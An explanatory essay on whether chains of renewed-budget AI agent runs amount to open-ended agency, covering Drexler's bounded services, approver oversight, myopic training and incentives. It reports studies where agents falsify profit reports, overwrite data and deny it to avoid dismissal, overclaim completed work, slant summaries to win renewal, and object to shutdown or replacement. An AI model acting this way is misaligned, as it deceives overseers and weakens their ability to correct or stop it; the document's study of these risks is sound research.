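# Renewed Budgets for AI Agents: Whether a Chain of Bounded Runs Becomes Open-Ended Agency

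## Budgets, renewals and the question they raise

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as writing and running code, searching the web or sending messages. It reads the result of each action and then picks the next. An agent asked to book a flight stops once the flight is booked, but research, marketing and software maintenance have no clear end point. People who give an agent this kind of work often set a budget, a limit fixed in advance on the time, money, steps or tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers charge) that it may use before it must stop. When the budget runs out, someone can renew it. After many renewals, it is no longer obvious that the agent is working under a limit at all.

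Suppose the maintainer of a small program for converting documents gives an agent $100 and asks it to improve the program. The agent works through the night, fixes some bugs, speeds up a slow function and stops when the money is gone. In the morning the maintainer finds a summary of the changes, a list of further improvements and a request for another $100. She grants it, and the next morning she finds a new summary, list and request. The list never runs out, because any version of the program could be improved. After twelve nights she has spent $1,200 without ever deciding to spend that much.

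Each night's work is an *episode*, one run of the agent under one budget. The maintainer is the *approver*, and each further $100 she grants for the same work is a *renewal*. The twelve episodes form a *chain*. The *harness* is the software around the model that starts it each evening, gives it tools and memory, and stops it at $100. Whatever one episode leaves for the next (the altered code, the notes, the list) is *carried state*. Without it, the agent would start the same job from the beginning each night.

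The maintainer could instead set a *cumulative cap*, say $500 for the whole chain, which no renewal can raise. Or she could use *automatic renewal*, in which the harness tops up the budget without a decision from her. As things stand, none of the twelve episodes is long, but the chain might still amount to *open-ended agency*, the pursuit of goals over a period with no fixed end, in which earlier choices shape later ones.

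### Drexler's bounded services

The idea that limits of this kind make AI safer, and not only cheaper, owes much to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with predicting, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. The main statement of the idea is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes a service as a task that a system performs for a client, and adds that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system has nothing further to achieve once it has translated the text, however much it knows about the world.

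The wiki entry *AI Services (CAIS)*, short for comprehensive AI services, has since used the phrase to define a service by those three bounds, in contrast to an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Sotala (2020) added that wording about eighteen months after the report appeared, but the contrast is in substance Drexler's. Drexler's (2019) slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico compare the two models. In the agent model, a single utility function (a numerical score for whole states of the world) ranks the possible actions, and the default goals are resources and autonomy. In the service model, an objective for the task at hand ranks them, and the default goal is to complete the task.

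Drexler drew the contrast in answer to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom held that a wide range of final goals would give an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself, keep its goals intact and gather resources. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but not for bounded tasks. A system that has one sentence to translate gains nothing by securing its existence next year, and any effort to do so is wasted. His argument requires that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the measure of success penalise resource use. Under these conditions, making the system a stronger optimiser should reduce its unwanted activity.

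The $100 agent meets those conditions only in part. Its budget limits its money and therefore its time, but its result is unbounded because nothing counts as having finished. A better optimiser spends less to reach a fixed result, but more money always buys more of "better software", so a request for another $100 follows from the task as the maintainer set it. Playing the best possible game of chess also has no defined finishing point, and Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that even an aim this narrow could lead a machine to convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

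Drexler does not discuss what happens to a service when somebody keeps renewing its budget for the same work. The closest passages in his report are about long or broad undertakings. People normally revise a long-term strategy as circumstances and preferences change, he points out, so adopting one need not mean a long-term commitment. His worked example of a broad undertaking is cancer research, which divides into many bounded tasks, with people overseeing how resources are allocated to them. Applied to the software, this would mean replacing "make it better" with "fix these five bugs", and then deciding afresh what comes next. In the maintainer's chain, the agent's own list determines what comes next unless she strikes something out. The division into tasks is also not always easy to picture, and *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of his ideas, reports difficulty in modelling how services would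 handle the cancer example.

The report also assumes that memory in digital systems is a distinct part, which engineers can wipe or withhold, so performing a task can stay separate from learning across tasks. For systems that answer questions, Drexler favours fixed copies without memory, each making a single decision with no knowledge of what came before. Designers of a chain with carried state deliberately give this up. Drexler also warned that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that services coupled together might show agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He had in mind many interacting services, but the warning plausibly also covers a chain, which couples one service to its own later runs. This extends his argument, and he offers no test of it.

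His later writing moves from single services to whole organisations. *The Open Agency Model* describes a division of labour in which generative models propose plans, critics help to select among them, and agents carry out the chosen actions under schedules, budgets and accountability mechanisms. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* develops this model by analogy with the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon, where planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units carry out bounded tasks with set scopes and budgets, and monitoring leads to revised plans. AI systems can fill most of these roles, but people still choose among the plans. The essay argues that finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended objective, and that even a grand project does not need a free-running agent. This argument assumes that somebody really chooses, and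 the essay does not consider what happens when the choice becomes routine.

A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* objected that people could also put time and budget limits on a single, unified agent. The objection seems right, and if it is, a budget alone cannot distinguish a service from an agent. Drexler's case then depends on the task ending and a person choosing the next one. Renewing the budget for the same unfinished work can weaken both conditions.

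### What a budget can bound

"The agent is on a budget" can mean that there is a limit on the resources it uses before its next stop, on the resources it uses in total, or on how long it runs without a human decision. These limits coincide when there is one budget and no renewals, which is probably why people seldom separate them, but they differ once the budget is renewed.

| | One budget of $100 | Renewed, no cap | Renewed, cap of $500 |
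|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before the next stop | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Total spending | $100 | no limit | $500 |
| Spending without a human decision | $100 | depends on how the approver decides | depends on how the approver decides, but never above $500 |

Renewal leaves the limit on spending before the next stop intact. The harness enforces it on the twelfth night exactly as on the first, and an agent that goes off course can waste at most $100 before it halts. (The protection covers money only. Deleting the wrong files costs almost nothing.)

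Renewal removes the limit on total spending. At $100 per episode, twelve episodes cost $1,200 and a hundred cost $10,000, and the $100 budget does not limit the number of episodes. Only a cumulative cap or a refusal to renew can limit the total. A cap works even when the approver is not paying attention, unless she can simply raise it when the chain reaches it, in which case it is effectively another renewable budget.

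How long the system goes without a human decision is harder to measure, because it depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose the maintainer thinks carefully before the first night, then approves each request from her phone without opening the summary, until the morning after the seventh night, when she reads everything. The harness has recorded a stop every $100, but the agent spent $700 between her first real decision and her second. An approval is a real decision only if it could have gone the other way had the work been different, and only the gap between real decisions shows how long the agent was on its own. Automatic renewal includes no such decisions after the start. A human approver may make one at every stop or hardly any, and the log of approvals will look the same in either case.

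### The veto view and the pause view

On one view, which can be called the veto view, the bound holds because a person can always decline to renew the budget. The best argument for this view is that the agent stops by default. An off switch protects people only if someone notices trouble and acts in time, whereas an agent on a budget stops unless someone approves more money, so an approver who is away, uneasy or undecided halts the work by doing nothing. She doesn't need proof that anything is wrong, and she doesn't owe anyone a reason. She also sees the results of each episode before funding the next, which makes twelve grants of $100 much safer than a single grant of $1,200 up front, and a mistaken grant costs $100 before she can look again. On this view, a long run of approvals is not evidence of carelessness, because a careful approver would also have approved all twelve grants if each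 night's work was worth the money. Drexler's agencies depend on much the same arrangement, with people revising plans as results come in.

On the pause view, however, a stop that is always followed by a restart is only a pause. A limit matters when it changes what happens. If the maintainer would have approved any summary that was not alarming, removing the stops would have changed only the timing of the twelve nights. Carried state preserves the work across each stop, and it can also preserve a plan. Notes from the third night may prepare for something that happens on the ninth, while no single episode looks like a long-term project to the maintainer. Nobody asks her to approve the project as a whole. Each morning she weighs $100 against one more round of improvements, and a series of sensible decisions can add up to a sum, or a program, that she would have refused at the outset. She also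 relies on a summary that the agent wrote. She can still decline on the twelfth morning, but that power does not limit the agent if no summary she is likely to see would lead her to use it.

The pause and veto views conflict less in logic than their slogans suggest. People who hold the pause view accept that the maintainer can refuse on the thirteenth morning, and sensible holders of the veto view would accept that her power to refuse limits nothing if she would approve the next run whatever the agent had done. They disagree about how her answer would change if the work were worse. That is an empirical question, and Drexler's writings cannot answer it because they contain arguments about design, not measurements of approvers.

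The approval rate is the easiest thing to measure, but it shows very little about how well an approver screens requests. Suppose two approvers each receive requests of which 90% deserve approval. The first approves 98% of the deserving requests and 10% of the rest, while the second approves 90% of all requests without looking. Their overall approval rates are 89% and 90%, too close to distinguish reliably from a log of approvals. If the work then goes permanently wrong, so that no later request deserves approval, the first approver will pay for about 0.11 further episodes on average, or $11 at $100 per episode, and the second will pay for nine, or $900.

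Evidence for the veto view would therefore have to show that refusals depend on the quality of the work. Researchers could plant a useless or out-of-scope episode in a chain and see whether approvers catch it, and do so as often at the twelfth request as at the second. The pause view would gain support if approval barely varied with quality, if approvers showed *habituation* (attending less to a request because they have seen many like it), or if people regularly ended up paying totals they had rejected when asked in advance.

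The veto view needs refusals to be easy, and that depends partly on how the agent behaves. Refusing is easy if the agent finishes what it can within $100, leaves the program in working order and stops without fuss when the answer is no. If agents instead plan past the end of their budgets, leave work half done so that stopping looks wasteful, or slant their summaries to win the next grant, each refusal becomes harder than the last and the approver has worse grounds for making it.

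## When a chain of bounded episodes equals one long run

The pause view depends on the claim that a stop changes little if the agent can pick up where it left off. For a computer program, we can make this claim exact. A program's *state* is everything its next step depends on, and a fixed rule *f* takes each state *s* to the next, *f*(*s*). A run of a thousand steps applies *f* a thousand times. Ten episodes of a hundred steps do the same, and end in the same state, if the harness saves the state at the end of each episode and restores it exactly at the start of the next. The result does not depend on how long the machine was idle between episodes or whether a person approved each restart.

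A chain that carries its full state from one episode to the next is one long run with pauses. An AI agent's full state includes its files, the text in the model's context window (the text that the model can read at once), any commands still running, and the random numbers that help to pick each token. Harnesses rarely save all of this, and the outside world changes during a pause, so in practice a chain is never quite equivalent to one long run.

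If the harness saves nothing between runs, the chain is a series of separate attempts. Each starts from the same point and can get no further than one budget allows. Repetition still helps when success depends partly on chance. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. But if the 10% means that the agent can always solve one task in ten and never the other nine, ten attempts are no better than one.

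Saving nothing between episodes requires more than deleting the agent's notes. Even if the maintainer of the document converter deleted them every morning, the next episode would still start from the altered code.

Real agents lie between the extremes, and how far a chain gets depends on how much *useful* state they carry between episodes. Suppose a job needs ten hours of work and each episode has a budget of one hour. With full carried state, the job takes ten episodes. If the agent spends the first 15 minutes of every later episode working out where it left off, the job takes thirteen. If recovery takes 55 minutes, it takes 109, and if recovery takes the full hour, the agent never gets beyond the first hour's work. Better notes can therefore let a chain finish much more work without any change in the budget.

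### Budgets that double

A fixed budget with no carried state limits how long a task can be. An agent that starts afresh every hour will never finish something that needs 100 consecutive minutes, however often someone renews its budget. The limit disappears if the budgets grow.

Suppose the first budget is 1 minute and each later budget is double the one before. With carried state, the first six episodes supply 63 minutes of work, and the agent finishes the 100-minute task 37 minutes into the seventh. Without carried state, the first seven episodes fail because even the longest has only 64 minutes, and the agent succeeds in the eighth, which has 128. The seven failures use 127 minutes and the success uses 100, for a total of 227.

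The total running time always stays under three times the length of the task, *T*. If the first sufficient budget is 2ᵏ minutes, the budget before it was half as large and too short, so 2ᵏ is less than 2*T*. The failed episodes together lasted 2ᵏ − 1 minutes, which is also less than 2*T*, and the successful run adds *T*.

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called contract scheduling. A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance and gives no useful result if interrupted. Russell and Zilberstein proposed in 1991 to run it repeatedly with longer and longer allowances. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the best possible worst-case ratio as 4, which the doubling schedule achieves. The ratio is 4 rather than 3 because it counts only completed allowances. A 65-minute task would have to wait until the 128-minute allowance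 ends at minute 255, nearly four times the task's length.

Wiping an agent's memory between episodes therefore limits it less than one might expect if the approver also agrees to larger budgets. An approver may naturally think, "It nearly finished, give it twice as long." After a few such decisions, the agent can do what it could have done in one long run, using at most three times the total budget.

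### How little an agent needs to carry

Evidence from mathematical reasoning suggests that fairly little carried state can be enough for a chain of bounded episodes to match one long run. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a small language model to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software keeps only about the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning, places them after the original question and restarts the model. The main version allows five chunks, or 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total, so the chain renews automatically up to a cumulative cap.

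On three sets of competition mathematics problems, this model scored higher than the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens without interruption. A version trained to use only 8,000 tokens did worse, so the later chunks helped. The chunked model kept improving when given a higher cap after training, and it solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens.

The carryover can also be too small. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, accuracy was lower throughout training. Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task where the method would fail and chose crosswords, because a solver has to remember every word already found. On 7×7 grids, two larger models with no special training did about as well in chunks as in one run. They did worse in chunks on 14×14 grids, where the filled entries can exceed the carryover.

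These are single problems with no tools, and the restarts come after a few thousand tokens, not after a night's work. Software maintenance is probably closer to the large crossword, since many small decisions have to stay consistent. But a maintenance agent can write to a disk, which holds far more than 4,000 tokens, so the agent is limited by how much it can read at once.

### What Schuurmans proved

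In principle, that limit does not restrict what a chain can compute. Schuurmans (2023) proved this in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by using a language model as one component of a Turing machine.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a controller with a finite number of internal states reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. Depending on its state and the symbol, it writes a symbol, moves one place left or right, and enters a new state. Some Turing machines are *universal*: they can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on the tape, and so can run any algorithm. A language model on its own is weaker. If it always gives the same output for the same input and can read only, for example, 4,096 tokens, it is equivalent to a finite, though astronomically large, table of responses. Computer scientists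 call such a device a finite automaton, and some computations are impossible for any finite automaton.

Schuurmans connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory made of labelled slots. A short loop does the rest:

1. The harness fetches the current instruction from one slot and inserts the symbol at the current position on the simulated tape.
2. It sends the resulting prompt to the model.
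3. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next instruction.
4. The harness copies these into memory and begins again, unless the next instruction is to halt.

Schuurmans chose to simulate U₁₅,₂, a machine that is universal although it has only 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, it responds to a 0 by writing 0, moving right and entering state B, and to a 1 by writing 1, moving right and staying in A. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. Two symbols and 15 states would give 30 cases, but in one state the machine does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, which leaves 29. He ran all 29 with the model's randomness switched off, and every reply was correct. Because no other cases can arise, the loop matches U₁₅,₂ at every step.

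Each call to the model is in effect a tiny episode that changes one symbol, and the model retains nothing afterwards. Yet the chain of calls can run any algorithm, given enough memory and time. Like any laptop, a physical chain has a finite disk, so it is not strictly universal.

Schuurmans deliberately limited the harness to operations that a finite automaton could perform, so that the result would not depend on a sophisticated harness. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still treats the reliance on parsing outside the model as a weakness, and removes that reliance with a construction in which a single prompt leads a Gemini model to apply 2,027 simple rules correctly.

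The theorem does not show that the model can do the maintainer's job well. The prompts contained the whole program, and the model only had to follow one conditional instruction at a time. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed even at this, and that he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". The proof also requires every step to be correct. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would have a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error.

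*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) found that networks with random weights can also perform universal computation, before any training. The only trained part was a codebook that translates symbols into inputs the network handles correctly. The paper concludes that training makes a model easier to program but does not add to what it can in principle compute. An untrained network cannot fix a bug or form a plan, so universality alone cannot make a chain capable, let alone give it goals. Schuurmans had earlier considered simulating Rule 110, a row of cells that change between two colours according to their neighbours, which can also support universal computation although nobody attributes goals to it.

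### The approver as a random stop

So far, nothing has ended the chain except the completion of the task. An approver can also end it, and the simplest way to model her is to suppose that she grants each renewal with the same probability *q*, independently of everything else. The first episode happens for certain, the second with probability *q*, the third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of episodes is the sum of this series:

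1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*)

An approver who grants 99% of renewals may feel only slightly more generous than one who grants 90%, but her chains last 100 nights on average instead of 10. The chance of reaching a twelfth night, which takes eleven renewals, is 31% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher.

If the budget also doubles at each renewal, expected total spending is infinite once *q* reaches 50%, because each further episode costs twice as much as the one before and is at least half as likely to happen. In practice, the maintainer's bank balance would cap cumulative spending even if no one had chosen a cap.

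The assumption of independence is doubtful. The same person answers each time, about the same project, so whatever led her to approve the fourth request probably applies to the fifth. Getting used to approving, and reluctance to abandon something she has already paid for, would make approval more likely as the chain goes on. A mounting bill would make it less likely. The state of the work also carries over from one run to the next. If the fourth night leaves the code in a mess, the fifth request comes from an agent working in that mess, and a good approver would then refuse several requests in a row if she received them.

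Applying the formula to an average approval rate also understates the length of chains when approvers differ. Suppose half of all approvers grant 80% of requests and the other half grant 99%. Together they approve 89.5% of first requests, which the formula converts to about 9.5 episodes. But the first group's chains average 5 episodes and the second group's average 100, so the true average is 52.5. Most of the spending comes from approvers who almost never refuse. The formula is best used to show how steeply chain length rises as approval rates near 100%, not to forecast the chains of any particular approver. Only records of real approvals can supply the rates.

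### Whether the episode or the chain is the agent

These calculations treat the chain as a unit, but the chain may not be an agent. The agent might be the model during a single night's run, or the whole arrangement of model, files and restarting software that lasts through all twelve runs.

There is a good case for treating each episode separately. What happens on the ninth night depends only on the language model running that night and the text it has in front of it. A plan from the third night has no influence if the model never opens the file, and the model may reject the plan even if it reads it. Older designs for artificial agents did not have this problem because, as *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, they kept beliefs, desires and intentions in lasting stores and consulted them together whenever they acted.

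*Position* (2025) distinguishes *continuity*, which holds within one running instance, from *persistence*, which holds across instances, and offers a behavioural test for both. If an agent persists, an observer should in theory be able to recognise it across separate runs by its behaviour. An episode has continuity almost automatically, but a chain has persistence only if its later episodes resemble the earlier ones in ways that distinguish them from another agent's.

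One reason to treat a chain of episodes as one long run is how people use these systems. Suppose the provider retires the model after the sixth night, and the harness starts a newer one with the same files and the same list. The maintainer would probably say that her agent had been upgraded, not that it had died. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) adopts this view as a design principle, identifying the agent with its lasting identity, memory and code, and treating the model, the harness and the server as replaceable parts. It also treats who may authorise a successor as a design question, which the approver in a budgeted chain answers at every renewal.

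The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar view from a different starting point. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* recounts his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on many machines around the world but is still one cart. The two views may differ on the maintainer's agent, which starts a new conversation each night and inherits only files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* would count it as the same agent, because that paper does not treat the chat transcript as the core of an agent's identity. If conversational memory is what matters, as Chalmers's account suggests, there might be twelve entities that share a folder.

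Whether a model considers a chain of episodes to be one long run can change what it says about being stopped. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were the running process, and others that they were their goal, weights, preferences or model family. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked the models whether a maintainer should end the running process and let a new process with the same weights take over the work, which is roughly what happens between two episodes. Models trained to identify with the running process rejected this 52 percentage points more often than the original models did.

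In another scenario, the maintainer would shut down the model's deployment and hand its work to an identical one. Models that identified with their goal approved 95% of the time, against 47% for the original models and 11% for those that identified with the running process. It seems plausible that an agent that identifies with its goal would accept the end of a budget calmly but care a great deal about the renewal, while one that identifies with the running process would object to the stop itself. But the models had no tools and were answering multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the preferences affect behaviour.

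A chain of bounded runs can be one continuous computation without being an agent. A program that prints the digits of pi could run on renewed budgets for a century, with perfect carried state, and would not be pursuing anything. Open-ended agency requires that earlier choices shape later ones in the service of some goal, and neither the length of the computation nor Schuurmans's theorem establishes that they do.

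The maintainer's chain comes closer to meeting the requirement. Its goal persists even if she deletes every note, because the harness starts the model each night with the same instruction to improve the program. Its plans persist only through state carried from one episode to the next. If the notes record which bugs the agent fixed, the ninth episode can avoid repeating the work of the third. If they contain a plan to restructure the program now so that a larger change becomes possible next week, and later episodes follow that plan and adapt it when something goes wrong, the chain is pursuing a long-term project in the ordinary sense.

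Drexler argues that a bounded task gives a system no reason to secure its future. This holds for an episode that fixes five bugs and stops, even if it is the ninth of twelve, but not for one that spends part of its $100 preparing for later nights. Both episodes cost the same and end on time, so the maintainer would have to read the notes and the code to tell them apart.

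## What the system and the approver gain from another renewal

An agent that spends part of tonight's $100 preparing for later nights acts as if it stands to gain from them. Whether it would gain depends on what its developers rewarded in training. The maintainer has her own reasons to pay for another night, and some of them can lead even a careful person to spend far more than the work is worth.

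### An agent with no stake in tomorrow

In theory, developers can remove an agent's reason to seek renewal by scoring it on the current episode alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked this out for an idealised agent that they call BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In an episode of *m* steps, BoMAI picks the actions that maximise the expected value of

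*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ

The sum has no term for the next episode. Opening the door ends the current one, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves the room. By then every reward that BoMAI counts is final, so money or a promise of further episodes would come too late to be useful. BoMAI keeps a full record of earlier episodes and learns from it, so carried state alone does not give an agent a reason to seek renewal, and that reason has to come from the agent's objective.

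The argument also requires BoMAI to have the right beliefs. BoMAI compares many candidate models of the world and plans with the most probable one. In one candidate, the reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. If nobody has ever changed that number, this model fits past experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that adopted this model would have a reason to persuade the operator to tamper with the number.

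Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is ½, each extra cell halves the weight. Keeping track of events outside the room should take extra memory, so the penalty lowers the starting weight of models in which those events affect the reward.

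Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a model in which the outside effects of its actions cannot change its current rewards. The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates, which requires BoMAI to consider so many models that no real computer could run it. The proof also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside effects can change current rewards needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The room must let no information out. Even if all this holds, the theorem does not give the episode at which the guarantee begins, and Cohen and colleagues have only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then.

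The maintainer's agent meets almost none of these conditions, because its code leaves the room every night. But the principle still holds that an agent whose score stops at the end of an episode gains nothing from another episode.

Such an agent may still mislead her. Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, but a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. If the maintainer's reaction each morning determines the agent's score for the night, the agent does best by writing whatever summary impresses her most. That summary is probably the one most likely to win another $100, so she could receive flattering reports for months even though the agent gains nothing from renewal.

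Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this kind of deception by trial and error, because the agent has no ambitions outside the room. They suggest that operators who have discovered a faulty answer use a later episode to ask for the best argument against the next proposal. The maintainer could similarly spend $5 on a separate run and score it on the faults it finds in the summary.

### How later episodes affect the score

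Developers can unintentionally reward an agent for its effect on later episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
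|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting adds ½ to the current round's reward and takes 1 from the next round's. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set their learning algorithms to count only the current round's reward, so the agents should have learned to defect. Frequent cooperation would suggest that training was also rewarding them for their effect on later rounds.

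With ordinary training, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then trained a population of agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents now often cooperated, though none of them had begun to count future rewards. Agents that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when their performance was compared, so they were more likely to survive and be copied.

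This can happen even without a population. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, led to cooperation in 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last choice mostly cooperates after cooperating, so Q-learning credits the current choice with a reward that the previous choice earned.

These were tiny programs, and the experiment had nothing to do with language models or budgets. But a company could plausibly create similar selection by training every version of its agent on single nights and then keeping the version whose customers renew most often. This would select for whatever wins renewals, which could be good work, or could be summaries that always make the program sound nearly finished.

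To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level, although it still reached 20% in one setting with a small population and frequent replacement. Moving the agents did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. The maintainer could do the equivalent by having a rival company's agent do the next night's work, so that no agent profits from the follow-up work it suggests.

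What developers call an episode may therefore differ from the period that training rewards. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the first the "intuitive episode" and the second the "incentivized episode", which he defines as the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The maintainer's agent may work in one-night episodes, but if its developers trained it on how each program had turned out a month later, the incentivized episode was at least a month. Carlsmith warns that going back to edit old rewards can also extend the incentivized episode.

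He also argues that a model could acquire goals that reach beyond the incentivized episode. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model with the goal of collecting coins over all time might do just as well, so the rewards would not favour the time-limited goal. Carlsmith suspects that goals have no time limit by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still have the goal of solving it after the five minutes are up.

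The main argument against this is that training penalises a model for pursuing a long-term goal whenever doing so lowers its reward now. If the model spent its five minutes writing an appeal to the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would score badly, and training would discourage the goal behind the appeal. That pressure may be weak in the maintainer's case, because the agent can serve a long-term goal without lowering its current score. An attractive list of next steps pleases her this morning and also makes another night's run more likely.

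Carlsmith suggests that a model trained with a budget of 100 clicks per task might learn that it has to finish within that limit. It is unclear how the model would translate the limit into days and weeks once it understood more about its situation, and he thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. A renewal is useful to an agent that has learned to finish the task and has used up its 100 clicks, but not to one that has learned to do what it can in 100 clicks.

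### What agents report when their position is at risk

Several recent experiments tested whether agents misreport their work when the report could lead to their dismissal. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four language models manage a company's finances. Each model read the accounts, calculated the year's profit and reported it to the board. The researchers warned it in its instructions that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and indicated that it might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years. Lu and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each model.

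All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. The models reported a false profit in 7 of 20 reports for 2022, 10 of 20 for 2023 and 14 of 20 for 2024. They also overwrote the original data 23 times. When Lu and colleagues asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even when shown the evidence.

Dismissal is close to non-renewal, and the false reports became more common as losses grew. But this compares good years with bad ones, not agents with and without a threat of dismissal, so a general reluctance to report bad news could explain some of the effect.

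*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with 1,532 test cases, each written in a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive. In the longest tasks, agents kept records and reported progress while the facts changed. Across nine models, the average rate of deception in these tasks was 31% in the neutral version and 87% with the inducement. Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%, and GPT 5.6-Sol from 1.5% to 48%. In coding tasks, the average with an inducement was 37%. The inducements included a warning that missing a deadline could lead to replacement, as well as rewards, weak checks and conflicting instructions. Because the averages combine them all, they show that the circumstances of a report matter a great deal, but not how much of the effect comes from the threat of replacement.

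*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that tying a model's rewards to success had almost no effect on how often it falsely claimed to have succeeded. In half of 240 runs, the prompt told the model that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The smaller of two model set-ups made one false claim in 60 tasks under this prompt and none under a neutral one. The larger set-up made none under either. The tasks were short, and a program checked every answer. Su expects false claims to be a bigger problem in longer work where the agent controls its own reporting, and the maintainer's chain is work of that kind.

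Agents also mislead people without any threat or promise. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested eleven agents on reading, writing or searching for files in an environment with deliberate faults. All of them sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they had not, and several models made up a file and presented it as a download. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The maintainer therefore has reason to distrust a summary even if the agent gains nothing from renewal.

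None of these experiments put a further budget at stake. A direct test would give agents the same half-finished work, tell some that their report will decide whether they get another $100, and tell the rest that they will get no more money whatever they write. Any difference between the two groups' reports would measure the effect of the possible renewal.

Su nevertheless proposes to give agents a stake in continuing, on the model of employment. In Su's theory, an agent can work hard and earn *u*ₕ in every period, or slack off, earn a larger amount *u*ₗ once and then earn nothing. If the agent values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, working hard is better when

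*u*ₕ/(1 − δ) ≥ *u*ₗ

With *u*ₕ = 8 and *u*ₗ = 10, δ has to be at least 0.2. An agent that values its future more is easier to keep working, but it also loses more if somebody stops it. Su acknowledges this and warns that a capable agent could learn to protect its position. The proposal puts back the term that Cohen and colleagues left out of BoMAI's sum. Su's simulation does not yet show that the risk is worth taking. Removing the agent's stake in continuing changed the return on investment by only 0.1%, because other incentives were already enough to secure its effort.

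### Why a sensible approver keeps paying

Economists studied budgets that stretch on request before AI agents existed. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term *soft budget constraint* for the position of state-owned firms under socialism, which could count on the state to cover their losses. In a passage included in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that loss-making firms never shut down, so they kept demanding more and barely responded to prices, which caused general shortages. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the concept to market economies as well.

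A funder that cares only about profit can end up keeping a failing firm open, as a government might do to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows this with a model of a bank. Good projects take one period to complete and poor ones take two. Each period costs one unit of capital, and the bank cannot tell which kind of project it has until it has paid for the first period. A poor project yields nothing if it stops there, but an expected return of Π if the bank provides a second unit.

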